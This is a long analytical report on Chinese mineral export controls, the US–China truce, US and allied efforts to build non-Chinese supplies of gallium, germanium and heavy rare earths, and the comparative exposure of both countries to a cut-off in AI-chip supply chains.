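If a Taiwanese company shipped a $3 million server rack to Texas, the threshold would be $3,000 of controlled Chinese rare earths. A generous estimate is that the rack's fans, pumps and other motors contain 3 kilograms of magnets, with terbium making up 3% of their weight. At $1,000 a kilogram, those 90 grams of terbium would be worth about $90, or 0.003% of the rack's value, far below the threshold.

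A spare fan shipped on its own could exceed the threshold. A $50 fan with a 30-gram magnet of the same kind would contain about 90 cents' worth of terbium, or 1.8% of its price, which is 18 times the threshold. The rule would therefore affect suppliers of fans and motors more directly than companies selling finished racks. Similarly, a chipmaking machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars might fall below the threshold while a replacement motor exceeded it.

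The calculation depends on treating the rack as one product. Sellers would have to give their customers a notice that applies the 0.1% test to each item that can be used independently, but the notice does not specify whether a server inside a rack counts as such an item. A legal analysis by JETRO (2026), the Japanese government's trade agency, concluded that the method of calculation remained unclear.

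The notice would also have to state the Chinese rare-earth share at each stage of production, and licence applications require contracts and proof of the final user. If companies complied, MOFCOM would learn a great deal about foreign supply chains. This would be an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

#### Advanced chips and AI

The announcement did not ban rare earths for AI chips. MOFCOM would review each application individually if the end use was:

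- developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below
- developing or making memory chips with 256 or more layers
- making the equipment and materials for those chips
- developing AI with potential military uses

The first category includes all leading AI processors. The 256-layer limit seems to describe flash storage, because HBM is not built that way. MOFCOM would normally refuse foreign military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least 50% owned by one of those companies. JETRO found no explanation of how the individual review for chips and AI would differ from the normal process.

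This gave Beijing discretion over the tools and parts behind most of the world's AI chips. It could approve nearly everything, delay one company, or demand information before deciding. Licensing of foreign-made goods was due to start on December 1, but a truce came first, so nobody knows how strictly officials would have applied it.

### The truce

China announced the measures ten days after the United States introduced its Affiliates Rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry presented them partly as a response to that rule. The measures also covered five more rare earths, rare-earth processing equipment, and some battery and superhard materials.

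On October 10 Trump threatened to add a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and to impose controls on critical software, and suggested he might cancel a planned meeting with Xi. The two met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed on a one-year truce.

| Government | Measures threatened or in force | Result of the truce |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Extra 100% tariff and software controls | Dropped |
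| United States | Affiliates Rule and port fees on Chinese ships | Suspended for a year |
| United States | 20% tariff linked to fentanyl | Cut to 10% |
| China | October controls on rare earths and batteries | Suspended for a year |
| China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended for a year |
| China | Port fees on American ships | Suspended for a year |

The White House also said China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, in effect removing the controls it had imposed since 2023. But in early 2026 yttrium shipments were small and scandium permits were delayed, which shows that the controls were not removed for every material.

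### What still applies in December 2026

On November 9, 2026, one day before its pause on the October 2025 controls was due to end, China extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On November 24, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on American military users remained.

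| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony (2023–24) | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for all American buyers | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| Bar on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |
| Licences for tungsten, indium and three other metals (February 2025) | Still delaying indium phosphide in June 2026 |
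| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for foreign goods (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

China's April 2025 rules still require exporters to get a licence for each sale of the seven rare-earth elements, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) confirms. These rules are easy to overlook because much of the coverage describes a "suspension" of rare-earth controls. An American company with no military customers can now buy Chinese gallium legally, but its supplier still needs a licence.

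Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The suspended controls will resume in January unless China extends the suspension again. By then Congress may have passed the MATCH Act, which China has threatened to respond to.

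### Did the controls work?

The argument that China's restrictions worked rests on events in 2025. Within seven months of China requiring licences for rare-earth exports, Washington had lifted its ban on chip design software, suspended the Affiliates Rule and cut a tariff. CSIS concludes that the need to negotiate over rare earths has repeatedly held the United States back from using its own economic tools. The software ban is the clearest example, because Washington lifted it less than a week after the deal on licences.

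Other American concessions are harder to attribute to the mineral restrictions alone, because China was also taxing American goods at up to 125% and buying few American soybeans, and financial markets had reacted badly to Trump's tariffs. The truce gave Beijing relief too. Washington kept its main restrictions on advanced chips and EUV machines, the ones China most wanted removed.

The earlier controls on gallium and germanium look much less successful. Wachtmeister thinks their main purpose was probably to deter further technology restrictions, but the United States tightened its rules twice while the controls were in force. A shortage of magnets put more pressure on Washington because it stopped car factories within weeks. The minerals most closely linked to AI hardware therefore gave China less leverage than those used in cars, at least until indium phosphide became scarce.

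Critics argue that restricting exports leads buyers to avoid China. CSIS says the rare-earth restrictions "backfired" by driving the United States and its partners to finance mines and refineries elsewhere. Smuggling weakens the controls sooner than these new projects do. A single shipping container could carry the weight of all the gallium metal that America imported in 2025. Magnets are much harder to smuggle because American factories need thousands of tonnes a year in particular shapes.

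Three years of evidence suggest that the controls lose their effect slowly. In early 2026, gallium prices were still about five times as high in Europe as in China, a gap that would have nearly closed if new plants and smuggling had ended the shortage. CSIS expects China to keep significant leverage while new projects are under construction.

China may have reasons to keep some restrictions even if Washington makes concessions. It has cut exports of raw gallium, dysprosium and yttrium much more than exports of processed gallium and magnets. Wachtmeister suggests China may want to keep profitable manufacturing at home and make it harder for rivals to build their own supply chains. This would explain why ordinary licensing has continued during the truce.

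In August 2026 Rhodium Group warned that China was ready to use its control of critical inputs against new restrictions on remote computing. The American rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, and China threatened countermeasures. But five days later China extended its suspension of the gallium ban. Its mineral controls had not stopped the United States from restricting rented chips that Chinese AI developers badly needed, and China had not yet been willing to end the truce over the rule.

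## How quickly could the United States replace Chinese minerals?

The United States and its allies could probably do without Chinese gallium by about 2028 and Chinese germanium by the early 2030s. Heavy rare earths will take longer, because the richest ores are in China and Myanmar. These estimates assume that governments keep supporting the new plants, which would struggle to stay open at Chinese prices.

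### Why new suppliers fail

A refinery takes years to build, but prices can fall sharply within months. Suppose a company decides to build a plant to make neodymium-praseodymium (NdPr) oxide, the main rare-earth ingredient of strong magnets, when the price is $80 a kilogram and its production cost is $55. If Chinese producers then use their spare capacity to produce more and the price falls to $51, the company loses $4 on every kilogram and still has to repay its lenders.

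These numbers are close to the real ones for MP Materials, which runs the only active American rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California. *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025) puts the company's costs at $50 to $60 a kilogram and its average selling price in 2024 at $51. The mine's previous owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015 after rare-earth prices fell.

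A bank can refuse to lend just because prices might fall. Construction grants don't remove this risk. The Defense Department gave the company Jervois a grant for a cobalt mine in Idaho, but Jervois suspended work there when cobalt became too cheap.

### The price floor for MP Materials

In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, agreed to guarantee MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. A quarterly filing by MP Materials (2026) gives the terms. From October 2025 to the end of 2035, the government pays the difference between $110 and a benchmark market price for each kilogram of NdPr that MP sells or stockpiles. If the benchmark is $70, the payment is:

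$110 − $70 = $40 per kilogram

MP produced 1,018 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the government would owe about $41 million a quarter, or $163 million a year.

Because the payment depends on the benchmark, MP still gains by negotiating higher prices with its customers. If it sells at $75 while the benchmark is $70, it receives $115 in total. Once its second magnet factory reaches full capacity, MP will owe the government 30% of any excess when the benchmark is above $110, which would be $6 a kilogram at a benchmark of $130.

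The $70 example is close to the market price when the two sides signed the deal. Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) put the floor more than $40 a kilogram above the Chinese benchmark. The first payment, for the last quarter of 2025, was $51.0 million, according to MP Materials' annual results (2026). At $40 a kilogram, that would cover 1,275 tonnes, but MP made only 718 tonnes of oxide that quarter, probably because the floor also covers NdPr in stockpiled concentrate that MP has not yet refined.

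The government's payments to MP Materials have fallen as the market price has risen. They were $42.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $17.6 million in the second, bringing the total to $110.9 million, according to Mining Weekly's *MP Materials results beat expectations on rising sales, US price support*. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the company expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes in the fourth quarter at around $100 a kilogram and to receive roughly $8 a kilogram from the government. The government would then pay about $8 million for the quarter.

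The Defense Department also bought $400 million of MP's shares, a stake of about 15%, and lent it $150 million to separate heavy rare earths. The department promised to buy all the magnets from MP's second factory, in Texas, for ten years, and guaranteed that the factory would earn at least $140 million a year before interest, taxes and depreciation. MP plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year with this factory and an expansion of its first one. Kannan and colleagues put American demand in 2020 at over 16,000 tonnes, including magnets inside imported products.

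MP already makes enough NdPr for 10,000 tonnes of magnets, but producing the magnets themselves will take longer. MP planned its first sales to General Motors for the end of 2026 and expects sales to stay modest until the second half of 2027. The second factory should begin test operations in late 2028.

The biggest gap is in two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium. Mountain Pass ore contains very little of either. Kannan and colleagues estimate that the mine could yield less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year even after expansion, whereas 10,000 tonnes of magnets could need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths. MP expected to start separating dysprosium and terbium on a commercial scale in the last quarter of 2026, and plans to supplement its ore with material from other mines and recycled magnets.

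The price floor covers only one company and only NdPr, not gallium or germanium. Other American producers without a guarantee have to cover their costs at the market price, so the deal could discourage them.

### Project Vault and the defence stockpile

A stockpile gives manufacturers time while new plants open, but it can't replace a supplier. The US Export-Import Bank (EXIM, 2026) announced Project Vault, a reserve for private manufacturers, on February 2. According to the Atlantic Council, EXIM will lend it up to $10 billion and private investors will provide up to $1.67 billion.

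A company commits to buying a certain quantity of a mineral, and VaultCo, which runs the reserve, then buys and stores it. If supply fails, VaultCo sells the mineral to that company rather than on the open market, so a manufacturer that made no commitment can't count on the reserve.

The reserve was still at an early stage in October 2026. *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry* (Jamasmie, 2026) reported that the reserve was preparing about $1 billion of loans. According to the Chinese financial news report *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (金融界, 2026), the first round would go to more than a dozen manufacturers, and VaultCo was talking to over 70 companies, many of which wanted particular magnets, powders and alloys. VaultCo won't disclose the quantities because doing so could move prices in such small markets.

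Even without an announcement, large purchases could raise prices. MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) reports that defence companies fear competition for scarce materials. The risk is real for gallium, because a year's supply for American factories, though only 19 tonnes, is about an eighth of what China exported in 2022, before it introduced export controls.

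The Deep Dive's *US Launches $12 Billion Critical Mineral Stockpile Plan, Initially Sourcing from China* reports that Chinese suppliers can take part in the first purchases. Buying from China makes sense for a stockpile, since a later export ban can't affect metal already in an American warehouse. China has suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to American buyers only until January 27, 2027, so VaultCo may have little time to buy them.

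Critics also question the reserve's costs and management. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, estimates that storage, insurance and financing could exceed $1 billion a year, or more than 8% of the reserve's planned size. Such costs had become unpopular by 1993, after which the government sold most of its Cold War stockpiles. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* warns that the reserve buys through commodity traders, who profit from the price swings it is supposed to reduce.

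Project Vault's main weakness for AI is that it serves manufacturers in the United States, while factories in Taiwan make most AI chips and servers. A gallium reserve in Ohio would help an American laser maker, but a Taiwanese supplier to Nvidia would need its own stocks or help from Taiwan's government.

The Defense Department keeps a separate stockpile for military needs and national emergencies. In July 2025 Congress gave the department $2 billion to buy more materials for the stockpile and $5 billion to invest in mineral supply chains.

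### Public loans and equity stakes

The government has used part of this money to lend to mineral companies and take stakes in some of them. In November 2025 the Pentagon conditionally offered $700 million in loans to the magnet maker Vulcan Elements and its supplier ReElement (Jamison, 2025, *OSC Commits $700M to Vulcan & ReElement for NdFeB Magnet Production*). In January 2026 it agreed to invest $150 million in Atalco, which owns the last working alumina refinery in the United States, in Gramercy, Louisiana, and plans to recover gallium there.

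The largest project is a $7.4 billion smelter that Korea Zinc plans to build in Clarksville, Tennessee, with American government financing. It would replace an old zinc smelter and recover gallium, germanium, indium and other by-products. Korea Zinc announced in December 2025 that it would open the plant in stages from 2029.

An equity stake gives taxpayers a share of any gain. MP's share price rose from $30 to $63 in the two weeks after its deal. But a stake doesn't guarantee customers or a good price, so the government's share of a gallium plant could become worthless if the gallium price collapsed. A stake also gives the government a financial interest in one company when it decides whether to help that company's competitors.

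### Pax Silica and FORGE

Rhodium Group argues that no single Western market is large enough to support an industry on China's scale, and that the United States therefore needs to combine its demand and production with those of its allies. The Trump administration has started two groups for this purpose.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Its early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, took part in the first meeting but were not among the first signatories. Members signed a declaration of shared aims that does not bind them to buy minerals, finance plants or share supplies in a crisis.

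The administration launched the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE), which deals only with minerals, in February 2026 at a meeting of more than 50 countries. It is a successor to the Biden-era Minerals Security Partnership. According to Resources for the Future's *Critical Mineral Policies for Supply Chain Diversification and Price Hedging*, the administration wants FORGE to create a trading zone with a reference price for each mineral at each stage of production. Members would use "adjustable tariffs" to keep cheaper imports from undercutting that price.

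If the reference price of NdPr were $110 and a Chinese shipment arrived at $70, the tariff would be $40. The tariff would protect every producer in the zone, whereas the MP agreement protects one, and buyers would pay for that protection instead of taxpayers. A magnet maker in the zone would pay $110 for material that its Chinese competitor gets for $70, so members would also need tariffs on Chinese magnets, and perhaps on motors and cars containing them. Such a system would be hard to agree on, and joining FORGE did not commit any country to it.

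Agreements between two governments have produced more specific plans. In October 2025 the United States and Australia each promised to invest at least $1 billion in mineral projects within six months. One of the first projects was a gallium plant in Western Australia.

### The projects

The table below lists the main projects for three groups of metals. Most figures are companies' or governments' own plans from 2025 and early 2026, and some dates will probably slip. The percentages give planned output as a share of American demand in 2025, which was about 78 tonnes for gallium (including gallium in imported wafers), 24 tonnes for germanium metal and dioxide, and 100 tonnes for heavy rare earths. The germanium and rare earth figures are imports, and leave out metal inside finished goods such as magnets.

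| Metal | Project | Planned output a year | Share of US demand | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Alcoa and partners, Australia | 100 t | 128% | End of 2026 |
| Gallium | Atalco, Louisiana | Up to 50 t | 64% | Uncertain |
| Gallium | Metlen, Greece | 50 t | 64% | 2028 |
| Gallium | Korea Zinc, South Korea | About 15 t | 19% | 2028 |
| Gallium | Rio Tinto and Indium Corporation, Quebec | 3.5 t at first, perhaps 40 t later | 4%, later 51% | Uncertain |
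| Germanium | Umicore, Belgium, using waste from the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Uncertain | – | First shipment in 2024 |
| Germanium | Korea Zinc, South Korea | 10 t | 42% | First half of 2028 |
| Germanium | 5N Plus, Utah | Up to 20 t | 83% | About 2030 |
| Gallium and germanium | Korea Zinc, Tennessee | Uncertain | – | In stages from 2029 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Lynas, Malaysia | About 300 t after expansion | 300% | First output in 2025 |
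| Dysprosium and terbium | MP Materials, California | About 200 t, mostly from outside material | 200% | End of 2026 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Carester, France | 600 t | 600% | End of 2026 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Saskatchewan Research Council, Canada | 45 t | 45% | 2027 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Iluka, Australia | Up to 750 t | 750% | 2027 |

The gallium plants look the most promising. Even without the Quebec and Tennessee projects, they would make about 215 tonnes a year, more than the 159 tonnes that China exported in 2022. The Australian plant alone could supply the United States if it sold all its gallium to US buyers, but its Japanese and Australian backers will want some too. Someone outside China would also have to purify the gallium and make it into wafers.

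The heavy rare-earth figures are misleading for a different reason, which is that most of the five plants need ore or scrap from elsewhere. At full capacity, the plants would together produce about 1,900 tonnes a year, far more than the United States imports. But Kannan and colleagues note that more than 99% of notable mining of the clays richest in heavy rare earths takes place in China and Myanmar. A separation plant without that kind of ore, or a good substitute, will run below capacity.

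#### Mines, smelters and recycling

The IEA puts the average lead time for a rare-earth mine outside China at about eight years, so a project that began today would start producing in late 2034. Developers have to map the deposit, get permits, raise money and build the mine, and they often have to design a new chemical process because each ore is different.

Producing minerals as by-products can be much quicker. The American and Australian governments planned for the Alcoa plant to start about 14 months after their agreement. Korea Zinc allowed about three years for its germanium plant. These projects are fast because the mine, the smelter and most of the permits already exist.

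Recycling also avoids the wait for a mine. Umicore's partner in the Congo recovers germanium from an old heap of smelter waste, and 5N Plus uses germanium scrap. MP will recycle magnets at Mountain Pass to supply Apple from 2027. But a magnet in a new car may not become scrap for 15 years, so recycling alone can't keep up with a fast-growing market.

Even a finished plant may take months to work properly. MP's first heavy rare-earth circuits performed as expected, but its chief operating officer warned that a minor disruption could affect separation for several weeks.

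### Japan's experience since 2010

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths for 16 years. In September 2010, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near disputed islands, Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. China denied ordering an embargo. At the time, Japan got about 90% of its rare earths from China.

The Japanese government quickly approved a package of about ¥100 billion, then worth $1.2 billion, for new mines, recycling, stockpiles and research into substitutes. In 2011 a state agency and the trading house Sojitz provided $250 million to Lynas, an Australian company, in return for a long-term supply of rare earths. When prices collapsed and Lynas nearly failed, its Japanese lenders lowered its interest rate and gave it more time to repay, while Molycorp, which had no such lender, went bankrupt.

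Japanese companies also reduced what they needed. In 2016 Honda introduced a hybrid car whose motor magnets contained no heavy rare earths.

By about 2020, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports had fallen to around 60%. Most of the progress was in light rare earths. Japan still depended on China for nearly all its dysprosium and terbium, so in 2023 the same two investors put another A$200 million into Lynas in return for rights to up to 65% of its future output of those metals. Lynas first produced them in 2025, 15 years after the trawler incident. Japan was still vulnerable that spring, as the stoppage at Suzuki showed.

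The United States is spending much more than Japan did, has its own mine, and can buy from plants that Japan helped to create. But Japan's dependence on China fell by only about three percentage points a year, and progress slowed once the 2010 crisis had passed and Chinese material was cheap again. American buyers could also lose interest in other suppliers if Beijing extended the current truce.

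### When each dependence could end

In this section, dependence on China for a mineral ends when the United States and its allies can produce enough of it to meet American demand if China stops exporting. The United States would still depend on its allies.

| Material | Possible date | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | By 2028 | The Australian plant and at least one other open roughly on time |
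| Dysprosium and terbium for AI hardware | By 2028 | Allied governments give chipmaking tools and data centres priority |
| Neodymium-praseodymium magnets | Early 2030s | MP's second factory reaches full output, and other American or allied factories supply the rest |
| Germanium | Early 2030s | The projects in Utah and Tennessee succeed |
| Indium phosphide | Early 2030s | Wafer makers expand outside China, using indium from South Korea |
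| Dysprosium and terbium for all cars, robots and weapons | No credible date | New mines open, or magnets that don't need these metals become common |
| Production that can survive at Chinese prices | No credible date | Costs outside China fall sharply |

AI hardware could become independent of Chinese heavy rare earths years before the car industry because it uses much less of them. At a generous estimate of 90 grams of terbium per server rack, a one-gigawatt data centre with 5,000 racks would need 450 kilograms. If dysprosium replaced the terbium and three times as much were needed, the 20 tonnes a year that Mountain Pass might yield would be enough for about 15 such sites. The metal would still have to reach the Asian companies that make the fans and pumps, and carmakers and the armed forces would also want it.

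Government support will have to last longer than any of these construction schedules. MP's price floor ends in December 2035, about a year after a mine begun today would normally open. If costs outside China haven't fallen by then, Congress will have to extend the support or accept that some new suppliers will close.

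## If trade were cut off, who would be hurt more?

China would probably lose a larger share of its economy, because its factories build chips into so many of the world's goods, while the United States would probably lose more AI computing power, because it buys most of the new AI chips. Both losses would depend heavily on how long the cut-off lasted.

### Direct and indirect exposure

Trade statistics miss chips that arrive inside other products. Most Taiwanese chips reach the United States inside goods assembled in China and elsewhere in Asia, according to Walters's *Losing Taiwan Semiconductor Would Devastate US Economy*. Economists count these chips using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry.

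Imagine a country that makes electronics and cars and imports all its chips. Making $100 of electronics takes $20 of chips and $10 of other electronics. Making $100 of cars takes $2 of chips and $30 of electronics. If e is the total value of chips behind $100 of electronics, and c is the same for cars, then:

e = 20 + 0.10e, so e = $22.22

c = 2 + 0.30e, so c = $8.67

Carmakers buy only $2 of chips directly, so more than three-quarters of their exposure is indirect. For hundreds of industries, economists solve all the equations at once by calculating d(I − A)⁻¹, where A is the table of what industries buy from one another, d lists the chips each industry buys directly, and I is the identity matrix.

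A country's exposure then depends on what it makes. If half its sales are electronics and half are cars, every $100 of sales relies on about $15.40 of chips. If electronics and cars are each a tenth of its sales, and the rest are services that need no chips, the figure is about $3.10.

In October 2026 Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study models both a shock to Taiwan's chip supply and a decoupling. The result is plausible because China assembles much of the world's electronics. In 2023 it still had 47% of the world's smartphone exports and 67% of laptop and tablet exports, according to Rhodium Group.

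Unless researchers correct for two gaps in the method, it makes the American AI industry look safer than it is. Input-output tables measure a chip's importance by its price, but a car may not work without a chip that costs a few cents. Standard tables also treat a data centre's processors as an investment rather than as an input to cloud services, so a cloud company that spends $10 billion on Nvidia chips can look barely exposed even though it couldn't grow without them.

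Most tables also combine chips with computers and other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, uses newer data that separate chips out. Measures of what a country buys also leave out the sales its companies would lose. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a scenario in which American chip companies lose 10% of their Chinese revenue at first and eventually all of it, while competitors in other countries pick up the sales.

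The 2.7 figure covers only chips, so it leaves out American dependence on Chinese minerals. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) used input-output data for all kinds of goods and found that American exposure to China was much larger than ordinary trade data suggest, though still modest for the economy as a whole.

Chip factories show a similar difference. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) reports that the American chip industry buys about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year. Companies with headquarters in the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95% of it, but they make only 68% in those regions. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share at more than 5%. That would be at least $1.35 billion a year, which is small but could include materials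 a factory can't run without.

### Estimates of a conflict over Taiwan

Other researchers have estimated how much GDP each country would lose in a conflict over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics published estimates in January 2024 (in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*) and again in February 2026 (in Insurance Journal, 2026). Finviz, summarising a New York Times report, gives figures from a 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association.

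| Estimate | Event | US loss | Chinese loss | Chinese loss divided by US loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry study, 2022 | Blockade | 11% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | 3.3% | 8.9% | 2.7 |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | 6.7% | 16.7% | 2.5 |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War | 6.6% | 11% | 1.7 |

China loses more in every case, but how much more varies a lot. The match between Epoch AI's 2.7 and Bloomberg's blockade estimate is probably a coincidence, because Bloomberg's model also includes trade barriers and a financial market shock. One of the main uncertainties in Bloomberg's model is how much of Taiwan's missing chip output other factories could replace.

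The 2026 war estimate implies similar dollar losses for the United States and China, roughly $2 trillion each, given that their economies were worth about $31 trillion and $19 trillion in 2025. A blockade would do less damage to the world economy than a war. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year and China's by about 7%.

### Rhodium Group's index

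Rhodium Group's August 2026 index measures how strong countries are in AI, not what they would lose if trade were cut off. It converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4 for each layer of the stack. For chips, it scores individual products, averages those scores into one each for manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication, and averages those three. It compares China with the United States and with a group of American partners: the other G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

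| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The scores add up to 13.9 for China, 10.5 for the United States and 6.7 for its partners. The sum is crude, because it gives telecoms equipment as much weight as chips. But it illustrates Rhodium Group's main argument that the United States by itself is behind China, and is ahead only when combined with its partners.

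The clearest example is semiconductors, where the American score is barely above China's and the partners have most of the strength. The American score is probably too low, because the three categories Rhodium Group averages don't include chip design, where Nvidia and other American companies lead.

China scores slightly higher than the United States on models because the score counts adoption as well as performance, and people download Chinese open-weight models more often. China's energy lead also needs adjusting because Chinese chips are less efficient. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware. With Chinese chips, that would fall to the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts.

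An average score is a poor guide to what would happen if trade were cut off. A country that scores 4 on nine kinds of chipmaking tool and 0 on lithography has an average of 3.6, but it can't print a chip. The combined score for the United States and its partners also applies only if they act together, and the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act shows that they don't always agree.

### What a year without new chips would do

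AI computing power grows so fast that even a short interruption would have a large effect. Epoch AI found that the world's total grew 2.6-fold in a year. At a slightly lower rate of 2.5-fold a year, a halt of t years would leave the total at 1/2.5^t of where it would have been:

- three months: 80%
- six months: 63%
- one year: 40%
- two years: 16%

The chips already in data centres would keep running, so AI services wouldn't stop. Developers would have to divide a fixed amount of computing power between training new models and serving users, and prices would probably rise. If factories then resumed their previous output and growth rate, AI computing power would stay about a year behind where it would have been without the cutoff.

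Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold, it will reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. With 72% of them in the United States and 10% in China, the two countries would have about 36 million and 5 million. Suppose Taiwan and South Korea then ship nothing for a year and only Huawei keeps making AI chips. Rhodium Group's scenarios for Huawei's 2027 output range from 1.2 million chips to more than 6 million, or about 0.7 million to 3.5 million H100-equivalents if those chips match the average power of its 2026 chips.

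| End of 2027 | With normal growth | After a one-year halt | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 million | 36 million | 40% |
| China | 12.5 million | 5.7–8.5 million | 46–68% |
| US lead | 7.2 times | 4.2–6.3 times | |

The lower Chinese figure is more likely because Huawei still needs foreign memory. The United States would miss out on 54 million H100-equivalents, several times as many as China, but it would still have far more computing power. A halt would therefore do great damage to American AI companies without putting Chinese ones ahead.

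### How long stocks last

Stocks of minerals and other supplies usually run out much sooner than machines wear out. Some of the main examples are:

| What stops | How long supplies or equipment last | Who feels it first |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas for Taiwan | About 11 days of required reserves | Taiwanese power stations and chip factories |
| New Nvidia chips | About a month of finished stock | Companies building data centres |
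| Helium | About six weeks in a shipping container | Asian chip factories |
| Gallium | About nine weeks of American use | Makers of lasers and power chips |
| ASML's servicing | 12–18 months before yields fall | Chinese chip factories |
| New AI chips for existing data centres | Several years of use from installed chips | Developers that need to grow |

China could therefore do harm sooner by imposing a strict mineral embargo than the United States could by stopping repairs to Chinese chip factories. American limits on new chips work faster, but most are already in force. China may have the advantage in a dispute that lasts a few months.

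A dispute of several years would probably favour the United States and its partners. They could have enough gallium without China by about 2028, though heavy rare earths would take longer. China would have to develop its own substitutes for the most advanced foreign tools, high-bandwidth memory and eventually EUV lithography. Foreign companies still had about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment in 2026, according to Rhodium Group, but their share is falling. Since the second quarter of 2024, sales by China's five largest toolmakers have grown at an average of 36% a year, while the five leading foreign companies' sales in China have shrunk by 3% a year.

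ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* discusses whether countries should measure economic security by "time to recovery" instead of self-sufficiency. Time to recovery is more useful here because it allows a direct comparison between losing a mineral refinery and losing a lithography machine. It also shows the value of cheap preparations. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic, but argues that mineral reserves and suppliers that chipmakers have approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage.

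### The 2026 Iran war

The war in Iran was a shock to the AI supply chain in 2026. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which Qatar uses to export liquefied natural gas. Qatar also supplies about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from the same gas. QatarEnergy stopped liquefying gas in early March after Iranian attacks, so its helium production stopped too.

Chip factories pass helium behind a wafer to keep its temperature even during etching, because no other unreactive gas carries heat away as well. Taiwan was also vulnerable to an energy shortage, because natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity and Qatar had supplied about a third of that gas. Chmura, an economic data company, warned of looming energy and helium shortages in Taiwan, which supplied 94% of American imports of graphics processors as of January.

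The fighting also damaged data centres. In March Amazon said that drones had hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Companies that had seen the Gulf as a source of cheap energy and investment had to consider the cost of protecting or duplicating their sites.

AI construction doesn't appear to have slowed worldwide. Epoch AI expected in April that a long crisis would slow some projects without seriously disrupting the overall build-out, and later chip sales support that forecast. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second, and the total computing power of the chips it shipped doubled. In late October Epoch AI still estimated that quarterly sales of AI computing power were growing 2.5-fold a year. Sales might have grown faster without the war, and worldwide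 figures don't measure how far individual Gulf projects fell behind.

However, the war is weak evidence about the effects of a blockade of Taiwan. The United States produces more helium than Qatar, chip factories can recycle some of the helium they use, and gas buyers can pay more for cargoes from elsewhere. But no one has comparable spare chip factories to make up for the loss of Taiwan's. The war does show that the supply chain can withstand the loss of a major supplier when others can fill part of the gap.

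### Is the United States far ahead?

*The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure* (Capri, 2026) argues that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the systems AI runs on. Nvidia has about 85% of the market for graphics processors, and its CUDA software makes switching to a competitor expensive. American technology companies also own many of the undersea cables that Chinese developers use to reach foreign customers. In 2020, US regulators blocked a cable link to Hong Kong that Google and Meta had backed.

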